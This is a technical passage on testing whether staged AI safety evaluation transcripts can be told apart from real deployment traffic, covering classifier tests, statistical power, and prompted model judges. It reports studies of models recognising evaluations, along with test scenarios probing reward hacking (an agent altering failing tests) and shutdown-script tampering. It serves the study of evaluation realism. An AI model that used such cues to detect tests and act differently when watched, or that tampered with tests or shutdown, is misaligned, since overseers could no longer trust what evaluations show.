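Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 of 100 evaluation transcripts in the test set contain a placeholder password that never appears in the 100 deployment transcripts. The classifier gives those 8 a score of 0.99, and its scores for the other 192 vary randomly around 0.5. It classifies about 8 + 96 = 104 of the 200 transcripts correctly, well short of the 113 needed to reject equality at the 0.05 level. The AUC compares only the ranks of the scores, and its expected value is 0.54, below the roughly 0.57 needed to reject.

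The *logit* of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.99. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) proposed using the average logit of one sample minus the average logit of the other as the test statistic. In the example, the 8 confident scores account for most of this difference. If the labels were random, all 8 would fall in the evaluation sample with probability about 0.003, so the test rejects equality of the two distributions.

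Cheng and Cloninger found a similar pattern in simulations. The logit and accuracy tests performed about equally when one distribution was a shifted copy of the other. The logit test had a clear advantage when the only difference was a small cluster in the tail of one distribution. The logit test's weakness is that one very overconfident score can outweigh the rest. Kübler and colleagues average the scores themselves, which lie between 0 and 1 if they are probabilities, and also found that this usually beat counting correct classifications.

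Accuracy is also harder to interpret when the samples differ in size. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025), a language model assigned documents to two groups with 86% accuracy, but always guessing the larger group would have scored 71%. Hediger and colleagues instead compute the error rate for each class and average the two. If the distributions are equal, this average is one half in the long run for any classifier, whatever the class sizes.

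They also show that the usual cut-off of one half can make a real difference undetectable when the classes are unequal. In the earlier example, the user names a file in 60% of evaluation transcripts and 20% of deployment transcripts. If deployment transcripts outnumber evaluation transcripts by ten to one, a transcript that names a file has only a 23% chance of coming from the evaluation (0.6/2.6). The most accurate classifier therefore labels every transcript "deployment", and the average of its two error rates is one half, the same as guessing. Setting the cut-off at the evaluation's share of the training set, here 9%, solves this because transcripts that name a file are above it and the others, at about 5%, are below.

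A sensible plan is to choose one score-based statistic for the p-value in advance and to report the accuracy for each class, because the bound on total variation distance depends on it.

### Permutation and calibration

The binomial distribution applies only to counts of correct calls. For the other statistics, the evaluator can use a permutation test:

1. Score every test transcript once and compute the statistic.
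2. Shuffle the labels among the test transcripts, leaving the scores in place, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this B times, and count the number T of shuffles that give a value at least as extreme as the original.
4. Report p = (T + 1)/(B + 1).

If the distributions are equal, the true labelling is one of many equally likely ones, so its result should rarely be more extreme than nearly all the others. Adding one to each count includes the true labelling and prevents a p-value of zero. In the study of the two groups of documents, none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real result, so the p-value under this formula is about 0.0001. The shuffles take very little compute because the evaluator does not retrain the classifier or score the transcripts again.

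The evaluator can check the whole pipeline by comparing deployment traffic with itself. To do this, the evaluator randomly splits the users in the log into two halves, labels one half "evaluation", and runs every step, including the cleaning. Over many random splits, about 5% of the tests should reject equality at a threshold of 0.05. A much higher rate indicates a leak or an error in the calibration.

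### Testing on every transcript

Holding out half of 600 transcripts leaves only 300 for training and 300 for testing. *Cross-fitting* uses all of them for both. The evaluator divides the transcripts into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, uses it to score the fifth, and repeats this until every transcript has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.

The five classifiers share most of their training data, and each transcript helps train the classifiers that score the others. The calls are therefore not independent, and the binomial distribution is no longer exact. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, prove that an AUC-type statistic is still approximately normal if the training method is stable, which roughly means that replacing one of n training examples changes the classifier's scores by less than about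 1/√n.

Chen and Lei tested this in simulations with 200 features and 1,000 to 3,000 observations. Cross-fitting with five parts falsely rejected equality in 3.6% to 5.2% of 500 trials, close to the intended 5%. It also had more power than a single split at every sample size, which they attribute mainly to the larger training sets.

That work was meant to check a classifier's predicted probabilities, and its simulation used logistic regression. A language model fine-tuned on a few hundred long transcripts may not be stable enough. A safer way to calibrate cross-fitting is to shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and repeat all the training for each shuffle. Shuffling the labels only after training is not enough, because the real labels have already shaped the scores. A thousand rounds of retraining are practical for word counts but take a lot of compute for a language model, so a single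 split is usually the better choice there.

A random forest doesn't need a separate test set, because each tree trains on a random draw of the data that leaves out about a third of the examples. Hediger and colleagues score each example using only the trees that did not see it, and compute the p-value by repeatedly shuffling all the labels and refitting the forest. In their simulations, this method had substantially more power than training on half the data and testing on the other half.

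### Transcripts that belong together

Everything so far assumes that transcripts are independent, but evaluators often run each scenario several times, and one user can supply many conversations. For example, fifty scenarios run ten times each do not provide 500 independent transcripts.

The first danger is leakage between the training and test sets. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, ten from each of 50 evaluation scenarios and ten from each of 50 deployment users. Every scenario and every user's project has its own name, and the scenarios are so realistic that no pattern in the names separates evaluation from deployment. If the evaluator splits the transcripts at random into halves, about 99.8% of the test transcripts will share a name with a training transcript, so a classifier can memorise which names belong to the evaluation and score almost 100%. If the evaluator keeps all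 the transcripts from each scenario or user on the same side of the split, no name appears on both sides and accuracy falls to about 50%.

The difference found with the random split is real, since those 50 scenarios are the whole evaluation and their names do distinguish it from deployment. But any short list of scenarios can be easily distinguished from deployment traffic in this way. Splitting by group is more useful because it tests whether new scenarios written in the same way would stand out.

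If a staged session re-creates a real one, both should go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned to label the real session "deployment" may give its staged copy the same label, which can push accuracy below 50% and hide a difference. To calibrate a test on such pairs, the evaluator randomly swaps the two labels within each pair.

The second danger is overconfidence, and splitting by group does not remove it. Ten runs of one scenario tend to be right or wrong together. If each of m calls has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

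mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is called the *design effect*, and the number of transcripts divided by it is the *effective sample size*. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 transcripts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If both samples have this structure and the evaluator treats the transcripts as independent, a test with a nominal 5% error rate will falsely reject equality about 24% of the time.

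Running each of the 50 scenarios 100 times raises the effective sample size only from 91 to 99, and further runs cannot raise it past 100. Writing 500 scenarios and running each once would give an effective sample size of 500. The correlation can also be much higher than 0.5. Lim and Neo traced a 0.92 share of variation to their source sessions. If ρ is 0.92, their 90 continuations (nine per session) have an effective sample size of about 11.

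A permutation test must also keep groups together, so the evaluator gives all the transcripts from one scenario or user the same label and shuffles the labels among groups. The test set needs enough groups to make a small p-value possible. With three scenarios and three users, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however many transcripts each group contains. The groups in the two samples should be similar in size. If every scenario has ten transcripts and every user has one, a group's size reveals its label and shuffling is no longer valid. The simplest solution is to draw the same number of transcripts from every group in the test set.

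### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 evaluation transcripts, each from a different scenario, and 2,000 deployment transcripts, each from a different user. All the numbers here are invented.

The evaluator shuffles them and puts 1,000 of each kind in the training set and 1,000 of each in the test set. Cross-validation within the training set selects the settings for a logistic regression on word counts. The evaluator then fits it to the whole training set and scores the test set once, with these results:

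| True origin | Called "evaluation" | Called "deployment" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 620 | 380 | 62% |
| Deployment | 420 | 580 | 58% |

The classifier is right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. If the evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic had the same distribution, the number of correct calls would follow Binomial(2,000, 1/2), with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 22.4. Rejecting equality at the 0.05 level takes 1,038 correct calls. The result is almost nine standard deviations above the mean, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the evaluator rejects equality. A permutation test with 9,999 shuffles would almost certainly give 0.0001, its smallest possible p-value.

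To find out how large the difference must be, the evaluator uses the bound from Michel and Näf. The estimate is the sum of the two shares minus one:

0.62 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.20.

Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1,000) ≈ 0.022.

For 95% confidence, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors, or 0.036, which gives a lower bound on TV of about 0.16. This calculation assumes the evaluator fixed the cut-off before looking at the test results. Michel and Näf also provide a version that searches over all cut-offs and lowers the bound to allow for the search.

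If the same table came from 100 scenarios and 100 users with ten test transcripts each, and ρ were 0.5 in both samples, each group of 1,000 transcripts would count as about 182 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 0.051 and the p-value to about 0.00007, while the lower bound on TV would fall to about 0.12. The evaluator would still reject equality, but could claim only a smaller minimum difference from the same 60% accuracy.

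## How large a difference the test can detect

In the worked example, a classifier with 60% accuracy easily passed the rejection threshold on 2,000 held-out transcripts. A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would pass it only about 23% of the time, so the test would usually miss a real difference. An evaluator should therefore work out in advance the smallest improvement over 50% accuracy that the test can reliably detect.

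### Power and sample size

Lopez-Paz and Oquab derived an approximate formula for power. Suppose the trained classifier has a true accuracy of ½ + ε, and the evaluator scores it on n held-out transcripts, half of each kind. Then

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The value z depends on the significance threshold and is 1.645 for a threshold of 0.05.

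The formula compares two bell curves for the classifier's measured accuracy. The first, given earlier, applies when the two distributions are equal and puts the rejection threshold at ½ + z/(2√n). The second applies when the classifier does better than chance, and has mean ½ + ε and standard deviation √(¼ − ε²)/√n. The numerator is the distance from the threshold to the second curve's mean, and the denominator is that curve's standard deviation, both multiplied by √n.

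For example, with an edge of 0.05 and 620 held-out transcripts, the test rejects if accuracy is at least about 53.3%. The classifier scores 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the threshold is about 0.85 standard deviations below the average and the power is 80%. The formula slightly overestimates power for small samples. For a classifier with 60% accuracy on 100 transcripts, it gives a power of 64%, while the exact binomial calculation gives 62%.

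Solving for n at 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 gives

n ≈ ((0.822 + 0.842 √(¼ − ε²)) / ε)²,

which is about 1.55/ε² for small edges.

| Edge ε | True accuracy | Smallest TV consistent with this edge | Held-out transcripts needed, both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.10 | 620 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 0.04 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 0.002 | 1.5 million |
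| 0.0005 | 50.05% | 0.001 | 6.2 million |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of transcripts needed. Raising the power to 90% changes the constant from 1.55 to 2.14, which requires about 38% more transcripts. Because n counts independent transcripts, an evaluator who ran each scenario several times should use the effective sample size.

Evaluators often have far more deployment transcripts than evaluation ones. If they compute accuracy separately on each kind and average the two, they can replace n with 4n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of held-out transcripts of each kind. With 400 of each, this is 800. Increasing the deployment transcripts to 10,000 raises it to about 1,540, but it can't exceed 1,600 without more evaluation transcripts.

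### Dividing transcripts between training and testing

The formula takes the edge ε as given, but ε depends partly on how many transcripts the evaluator uses for training. Moving transcripts from testing to training usually raises ε but lowers n. Power depends mainly on ε√n, so the evaluator wants the split that maximizes this product.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator has 2,000 transcripts and the classifier improves with training as follows.

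| Training | Testing | Edge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.030 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.040 | 81% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.045 | 64% |

The third split produces the best classifier and the weakest test.

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* that the usual even split between training and test data maximises power for a linear classifier when the data are normally distributed, the two samples are equal in size and the difference between them is small. In that setting, the classifier's edge over chance grows with the square root of the training size. Power then depends on the square root of the product of the training and test sizes, which is largest when the two are equal. Training on 80% of the data and testing on 20% requires only about 25% more transcripts for the same power.

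Other classifiers improve at different rates, which changes the best split. If the edge grows as the a-th power of the training size, the best share of transcripts to train on is 2a/(2a + 1). This is one half for a = ½ and one third for a = ¼, so more transcripts should be kept for testing when the classifier has almost stopped improving. The evaluator can estimate the rate by training on pilot samples of several sizes and measuring the edge by cross-validation.

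Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the choice of classifier involves the same trade-off. A flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns than a simple one, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. With a few hundred transcripts, a logistic regression on word counts may therefore give a more powerful test than a language model that would do better with unlimited data.

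### Differences confined to rare transcripts

As the placeholder-password example showed, accuracy is poor at detecting a difference that affects only a few transcripts. Suppose that users paste in a corrupted file in 0.1% of deployment transcripts but never in the evaluation, and that the two distributions are otherwise the same. Such a small group can still matter, because it is large enough to contain all the sham browser searches in GPT-5.4's traffic, which occur at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns.

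The TV here is 0.001, so even the optimal classifier has an edge of 0.0005. It labels the corrupted-file transcripts "deployment" and all the others "evaluation", because the others are slightly more common in the evaluation. By the formula, an accuracy test with this classifier would need about 6.2 million held-out transcripts. A classifier that recognises corrupted files but guesses at random on everything else has half the edge and would need about 25 million.

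This loss of sensitivity comes almost entirely from counting transcripts that carry no information about the difference. The evaluator can instead count only transcripts whose "deployment" score exceeds a high cut-off fixed before the test. Suppose the classifier singles out corrupted files perfectly, so that every transcript above the cut-off comes from deployment. If the two distributions were equal, each of these transcripts would be equally likely to come from either sample, and the probability that five out of five came from deployment would be 1/32, or about 0.031. Five such transcripts are therefore enough to reject at the 0.05 level, but four are not, because the probability would be 0.0625.

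The evaluator therefore needs at least five corrupted-file transcripts in the held-out deployment sample. A sample of 6,700 transcripts contains 6.7 such transcripts on average and has about an 80% chance of containing five or more. Adding 6,700 evaluation transcripts to compare against brings the total to 13,400, less than 1/400 of the number the accuracy test needs.

Even a few false alarms greatly increase the number of transcripts needed. If the classifier also gives extreme scores to 0.1% of ordinary transcripts in both samples, the test requires nearly 20,000 transcripts per sample. At 1%, it requires about 130,000.

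Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, give a general result that explains the saving. Let s be the difference between the shares of the two samples that a classifier flags. Let τ be the flagged share times the unflagged share, taking the smaller of the values for the two distributions. A suitable test keeps the probability of each kind of error below δ if the number of test transcripts per side is at least

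c × (log(1/δ)/s) × (1 + τ/s),

where c is a constant. This assumes that τ is also small when the distributions are equal. A classifier that flags about half of all transcripts has τ = ¼, so the requirement grows as 1/s². One that flags very few has τ no larger than s, and the requirement grows only as 1/s. For s = 0.001, that is the difference between a million and a thousand, before the constants. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the classifier with the fewest errors is not necessarily the best one for testing, and that evaluators should look for lopsided classifiers that still separate the samples well.

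To get this benefit, the evaluator must calculate the p-value from the number of flagged transcripts, for example with a permutation test. The Binomial(n, ½) threshold allows for far more noise than a lopsided classifier produces. With that threshold, even the optimal classifier in the example would need millions of transcripts, although it flags only corrupted files. The evaluator also has to raise the classifier's cut-off above the usual one half, as Michel and Näf did, so that it does not flag ordinary transcripts at random.

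Training is the larger obstacle, because the classifier can learn common differences fairly easily but may see few or no examples of a rare one. Cheng and Cloninger mixed computer-generated handwritten digits into a sample of real ones. With 300 images in total, half of them used for training, the test had power close to 1 when at least 40% of that sample was generated. If corrupted files appear in 0.1% of deployment transcripts, a training set with 1,000 of those transcripts contains one corrupted file on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

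Even 6,700 deployment transcripts would contain only six or seven examples, and nothing would mark them as important. If 10,000 different words each appear in exactly six of the 13,400 training transcripts, about 156 of them will appear only in deployment transcripts by chance, since the probability for each is 1/64. A classifier that relied on all 156 would flag about 7% of ordinary held-out transcripts, and the test would again need several hundred thousand transcripts per side.

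Particle physicists face a similar problem when they train a classifier to separate collision data that may contain a few traces of a new particle from a reference sample that contains none. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the classifier's ability to pick out such events depends strongly on how many the data contain. The paper notes that the classifier is likely to learn random differences between the samples if there are none, and approaches the performance of one trained on correctly labelled events if there are many.

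Prior knowledge about a difference can make it easier to detect. In *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024) built information about a family of possible particles into the classifier. On a standard benchmark, their method detected signals about ten times weaker than earlier methods could, provided that the true signal belonged to the chosen family. An evaluator who already suspects that corrupted files are missing from the evaluation can write a rule that detects them. The rule needs no training data, so every transcript is available for testing. Prior knowledge doesn't help with a rare kind of transcript that nobody has thought of.

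### How accuracy compares with the best possible test

A different statistic might detect the same difference with fewer transcripts. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman studied how much power a test loses by using accuracy as its statistic, in a case simple enough to solve mathematically (*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, 2016). Each observation is a list of d normally distributed measurements. The two samples have the same known spread and correlations, and can differ only in their averages. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the samples with a flat boundary.

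Their benchmark was the *minimax* power, the highest power that any test can guarantee against every difference of a given size. Hotelling's test, an extension of the familiar t-test to many measurements, achieves it in this setting. In the final version of the work, Kim and colleagues derived these approximations for small differences when d and n are of similar size:

- Best possible power: Φ( nρ²/√(32d) − z )
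- Power of the accuracy test: Φ( nρ²/√(32πd) − z )

Here n is the total number of observations, split evenly between the two samples and between training and testing, and ρ measures the distance between the samples' averages relative to the spread.

The two expressions depend on n, d and ρ in the same way, so the accuracy test achieves the best possible *rate*. For both tests, the number of observations needed grows as √d/ρ². If ρ stays the same, 100 times as many measurements per observation therefore require only ten times as many observations. Accurate prediction usually requires n to grow in proportion to d, so a test can detect a difference well before the classifier can sort individual cases accurately. In the setting that Kim and colleagues analysed, the classifier's accuracy approaches 50% as the samples grow, yet the test keeps useful power.

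The accuracy test needs at least √π, or about 1.77, times as many observations as Hotelling's test because of the extra π in its formula. By these formulas, the accuracy test has about 40% power when Hotelling's test has 80%. The final analysis supports a minimum factor of 1.77, rather than the minimum of 6.3 that Rosenblatt and colleagues estimated from the 2016 version.

Kim and colleagues found the same factor of 1.77 when the spread is unknown, comparing a classifier that ignores correlations between measurements with a version of Hotelling's test that also ignores them. They also extended the result to a family of distributions with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common. The rate stayed the same, and among the distributions they examined, the accuracy test was relatively more efficient when the tails were heavier.

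Simulations broadly agree with the theory. With 200 observations in each sample and 200 measurements per observation, Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy test's power closely matched their formula and was lower than that of Hotelling's test. In simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues, tests that compared averages directly still had more power than accuracy tests on heavy-tailed data, but by a smaller margin. Neither approach was clearly better when the averages differed in a direction in which the correlated measurements varied little. Drawing the test sets repeatedly with replacement let accuracy take more possible values and raised its power, but the direct tests still had more.

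The evaluator can't use these results to work out how many long transcripts to collect. The Gaussian results assume that the two groups can differ only in the averages of measurements chosen in advance. Staged transcripts might differ from deployment traffic only in the order of events, and a linear classifier on word counts would miss that however many transcripts the evaluator collected. The factor of 1.77 is also relative to Hotelling's test, and there is no equivalent best test for whole transcripts.

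Kim and colleagues show that, for any classifier and any kind of data, if the classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by at least a fixed amount as the samples grow, the test's power approaches 1. But this assumes that the classifier has found a difference, which the evaluator cannot take for granted.

Theories with weaker assumptions give requirements too large to be useful. Gerber and colleagues studied smooth distributions over d measurements. If the only restriction is a limit on how steeply the probability density can change, the worst-case sample size grows as

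1/TV^(2 + d/2).

For a TV of 0.1, the required sample size is 10⁷ with ten measurements and 10⁵² with 100, up to a constant. Accuracy tests achieve this rate, and no other test can do better in the worst case. Real transcripts are much more regular than the worst case, and a pretrained language model already captures many of their regularities. The sample size needed for transcripts is probably between the Gaussian figure and the worst case, but that range is too wide for planning.

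Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when the analyst can specify the difference of interest and the data are scarce or have little structure. They recommend a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify and the data are abundant or highly structured. Transcripts usually fit the second description. But if the evaluator's main worry is that staged users write longer messages, comparing message lengths directly will probably require fewer transcripts.

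### Stating the smallest detectable difference in advance

Before running the test, the evaluator can turn the power formula round. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the smallest detectable edge is approximately

ε ≈ 1.24/√n.

For the worked example, with 2,000 independent held-out transcripts, the evaluator could report that the test has 80% power if the trained classifier's true accuracy is at least 52.8%, which is 0.028 above chance. If the transcripts instead came from 100 scenarios and 100 users, with the correlations assumed earlier, the effective sample size would be about 364 and the required accuracy would rise to 56.5%.

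If the evaluator plans to count extreme scores, they should also state what rare differences that test can detect. With 1,000 held-out transcripts per side, it has 80% power to detect a kind of transcript that is absent from the evaluation and makes up about 0.67% of deployment. This holds only if the classifier has learned to recognise that kind and raises no false alarms. The evaluator should therefore report the expected number of examples of that kind in the training set, which is between six and seven for 1,000 deployment transcripts. If the evaluator runs both tests, each needs a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.025, and the smallest detectable differences become somewhat larger.

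The evaluator should choose the target edge before seeing the results. Calculating power afterwards from the observed accuracy adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the rejection threshold always gives a power of 50%, whatever the sample size.

The 52.8% corresponds to a TV of 0.056 only for the optimal classifier, so it doesn't show that the test can detect every TV of 0.056 or more. Suppose the TV is 0.06. The optimal classifier would then have an edge of 0.03, which would give the test 85% power. If the trained classifier has an edge of only 0.01, the power on the same 2,000 transcripts is 23%.

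## Using a language model as the judge instead of training a classifier

Fifty staged transcripts are too few to train a classifier that could detect a subtle difference from deployment traffic. Most researchers who measure the realism of evaluations don't train a classifier. They prompt a language model to judge which transcripts come from a test.

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on the text of safety evaluations and real traffic and reported its held-out accuracy, so the evidence on how realistic current evaluations are comes almost entirely from prompted judges. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an evaluation predicts deployment only if its inputs represent deployment inputs, but compares harmful-request benchmarks with real chatbot queries by text similarity rather than with a trained classifier. *State Machine Guided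 Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a test in which a trained logistic regression or small neural network separates real traces from synthetic ones, but those traces are system logs, not conversations with a model.

### One transcript at a time or two

Needham and colleagues started this line of work in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Souly and colleagues reused those prompts. They loaded each transcript into a model's context as if the model had just taken part in it, then asked the question in a final message. The detector that Williams and colleagues ran on ChatGPT traffic also read one transcript at a time.

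In this format the judge has to choose its own cut-off for calling a transcript an evaluation. A judge that labels every transcript "evaluation" scores 50%, even if it would rate the staged transcripts as more likely to be evaluations than the real ones. Showing the judge one transcript of each kind and asking which is real avoids this problem. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) defines the *realism win rate* as the share of pairs in which the judge picks the staged transcript as the real one.

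Pairwise accuracy corresponds to the AUC. Suppose the judge gives each transcript a suspicion score s, picks the higher one as the evaluation, and tosses a coin when the scores are equal. For a random evaluation transcript E and a random deployment transcript D, its accuracy is

Pr(s(E) > s(D)) + ½ Pr(s(E) = s(D)),

which is the AUC of the scores. The realism win rate is 1 minus this. Pairwise accuracy is not directly comparable with accuracy on single transcripts. If the scores follow two bell curves whose means are half a standard deviation apart, the best cut-off gives 60% accuracy on single transcripts, and the same scores give 64% on pairs.

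A win rate also gives a lower bound on TV. A pairwise judge has to decide whether it is looking at (evaluation, deployment) or (deployment, evaluation). Each position in the two orderings can be made to hold the same transcript with probability 1 − TV, so the distance between the two orderings is at most 1 − (1 − TV)². An accuracy of a requires a distance of at least 2a − 1. Rearranging, and writing w for the win rate 1 − a,

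TV ≥ 1 − √(2w).

This is the formula given earlier for the AUC, but it holds even if the judge has no consistent score, as long as the order is random and the evaluator draws the transcripts independently. If the evaluator matches the pairs by task, the bound applies to the average TV within a task.

### What researchers have found with prompted judges

In the UK AI Security Institute's matched-task comparison, published in April 2026, three Claude models each judged staged sessions that they had produced themselves. Souly and colleagues randomised the order, drew the wording of the question from eight prompts, and had the judge write a short explanation before answering. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 62%, while most of the models scored below 50%. When the models saw one transcript at a time, they called real and staged sessions "evaluation" at similar rates.

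Souly and colleagues do not report the number of pairs, so the 62% alone does not show whether the best judge could tell the sessions apart. With 50 pairs, 62% is 31 correct answers, and the probability of getting a result at least that far from 25 in either direction by guessing is 0.12. With 100 pairs, the probability falls to 0.021, which is significant at a threshold of 0.05. But 62% was the best of three results, so the threshold should be about 0.017, and the result with 100 pairs would not be significant either. With 200 pairs, the p-value would be below 0.001, which is significant even at the stricter threshold.

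Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to measure an improvement. They worked with Petri, an open-source tool for running audits with an auditor model. Their five scenarios tested for reward hacking, which here means that a coding agent alters a failing test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In each scenario, the test was impossible to pass and the user asked the agent not to change it. The researchers ran each scenario ten times and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge to compare the 50 transcripts with 25 real Claude Code sessions from the paper's first author.

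The staged transcripts won 4.6% of comparisons when the auditor invented everything itself and 32.8% when it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Some of the codebases closely matched the scenarios. For example, the codebase for a scenario about plotting contained a real bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The staged transcripts were slightly less realistic with less relevant codebases.

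Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the agent can tamper with the shutdown script and learns that a newer model will replace it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%.

OpenAI's study of June 2026 used the most closely matched pairs. Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a real coding session and two continuations in random order, one real and one with simulated tool results. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of the four aids described earlier, and in 49.5% when it had all four. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately improved the simulator's prompt and the judge's, so the final judge was stronger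 than one with an untuned prompt.

The 49.5% result is still weaker evidence of a match than it appears. The agents tuned the simulator against this judge, and a judge not used in the tuning might do better. In addition, GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. Two models are unlikely to write identically, so there was almost certainly a difference that the judge did not use. It may have noticed two styles without knowing which belonged to the real session. A classifier trained on labelled examples could have learned which was which.

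The table converts the figures into lower bounds on TV, before any allowance for chance.

| Comparison | Realism win rate | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, invented materials | 4.6% | 0.70 |
| Kissane and colleagues, real materials | 32.8% | 0.19 |
| Williams and colleagues, no aids | 11.6% | 0.52 |
| Williams and colleagues, all aids | 49.5% | 0.005 |
| Souly and colleagues, best judge | 38% | 0.13 |

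The low win rates are strong evidence of a difference. The 49.5% is consistent with any TV above 0.005.

### Position bias

A judge's answer can depend on which transcript comes first. Menon measured this in 2026 in a project for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentoring scheme. The study used ten staged transcripts, five about shutdown and five about an agent that discovers it is being monitored, and ten real technical conversations from WildChat. The judges compared every staged transcript with every real one three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario.

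Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. The win rate of the staged transcripts was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but judged the same transcript to be genuine work when it came second.

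If the evaluator always puts the staged transcript in the same place, position bias can make the test report a difference between two identical samples. Randomising the order prevents this, but the bias still makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a judge would be right in 90% of pairs without position bias, but in 40% of pairs it ignores the content and calls the second transcript real. Its accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. *OSCAR* (2026) shows the same effect in a statistical model of judges' preferences. In its worked example, leaving position out of the model lowers a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality from its true value of 1 to 0.528.

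A better remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas that also uses pairwise judges, combines the two verdicts into one outcome and treats the pair as the statistical unit, because counting the verdicts separately would double the apparent sample size. Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, obtained 100 judgments per model from 50 matched tasks, so they had at most 50 independent pairs per model.

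Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs in both orders and gives 62 correct verdicts out of 100. If its answer never depends on the order, it is right about 31 pairs and wrong about 19, and the two-sided p-value is 0.12. Suppose instead that its answer changes with the order on 22 pairs, and that it is right both times on 20 and wrong both times on 8. Each of the 22 pairs contributes one correct verdict no matter which answer is right, so the evaluator sets them aside and compares 20 with 8, which gives a p-value of 0.036. Treating the 100 verdicts as independent gives 0.021 in both cases, which is too small.

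### Many comparisons from few transcripts

Comparing every staged transcript with every real one creates the same problem on a larger scale. With 50 staged transcripts and 25 real ones, Kissane and colleagues had 1,250 comparisons for each version of the auditor. If these were independent and the two samples shared a distribution, the win rate would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. But one unusually convincing transcript can win all 25 of its comparisons. For a judge with consistent scores, m staged transcripts and n real ones, the standard deviation is

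√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)),

or 7.1 points here. By this measure, 32.8% is about 2.4 standard deviations below parity instead of 12. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 50 transcripts come from five scenarios and the 25 sessions from one person.

Lim and Neo accounted for this kind of dependence by calculating the uncertainty from their ten source sessions instead of the 90 continuations. The continuations' win rate was 1.2 points below that of the sessions they continued, with a 95% interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 points above. The interval is narrow even with only ten sessions because the pairing removes most of the variation.

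### When pairs and single scores disagree

The correspondence between pairwise accuracy and AUC assumes that the judge would rate a transcript the same way alone as in a pair. Menon tested this by having the same judges rate each transcript alone three times, from 0 (synthetic) to 10 (real), and averaging the ratings. Every real transcript had a higher average than every staged one, so the ratings had an AUC of 1 and predicted that staged transcripts would win 0% of comparisons. But in pairs, after balancing for position, staged transcripts won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

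Sonnet 4.5 detected a difference when rating transcripts one at a time that it had missed when comparing them in pairs. Five staged and ten real transcripts are enough for the single ratings to reject equality, because random labels would put all five staged transcripts at the bottom in only one of 3,003 arrangements. An evaluator who had run only the pairwise test might have reported almost no difference.

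Kissane and colleagues preferred to have the judge compare pairs of transcripts. When Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labeled real Claude Code sessions as evaluations, and its ratings clustered around a few values. The win rate from paired comparisons varied more smoothly, which made small improvements easier to see.

Other evidence on whether the judge should compare pairs or rate transcripts singly is mixed. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites a comparison in which irrelevant features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of single ratings. It also notes that pairs can reveal subtler differences when no misleading features are present. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts were sometimes intransitive, with transcript A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which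 cannot happen if each transcript has a single realism score.

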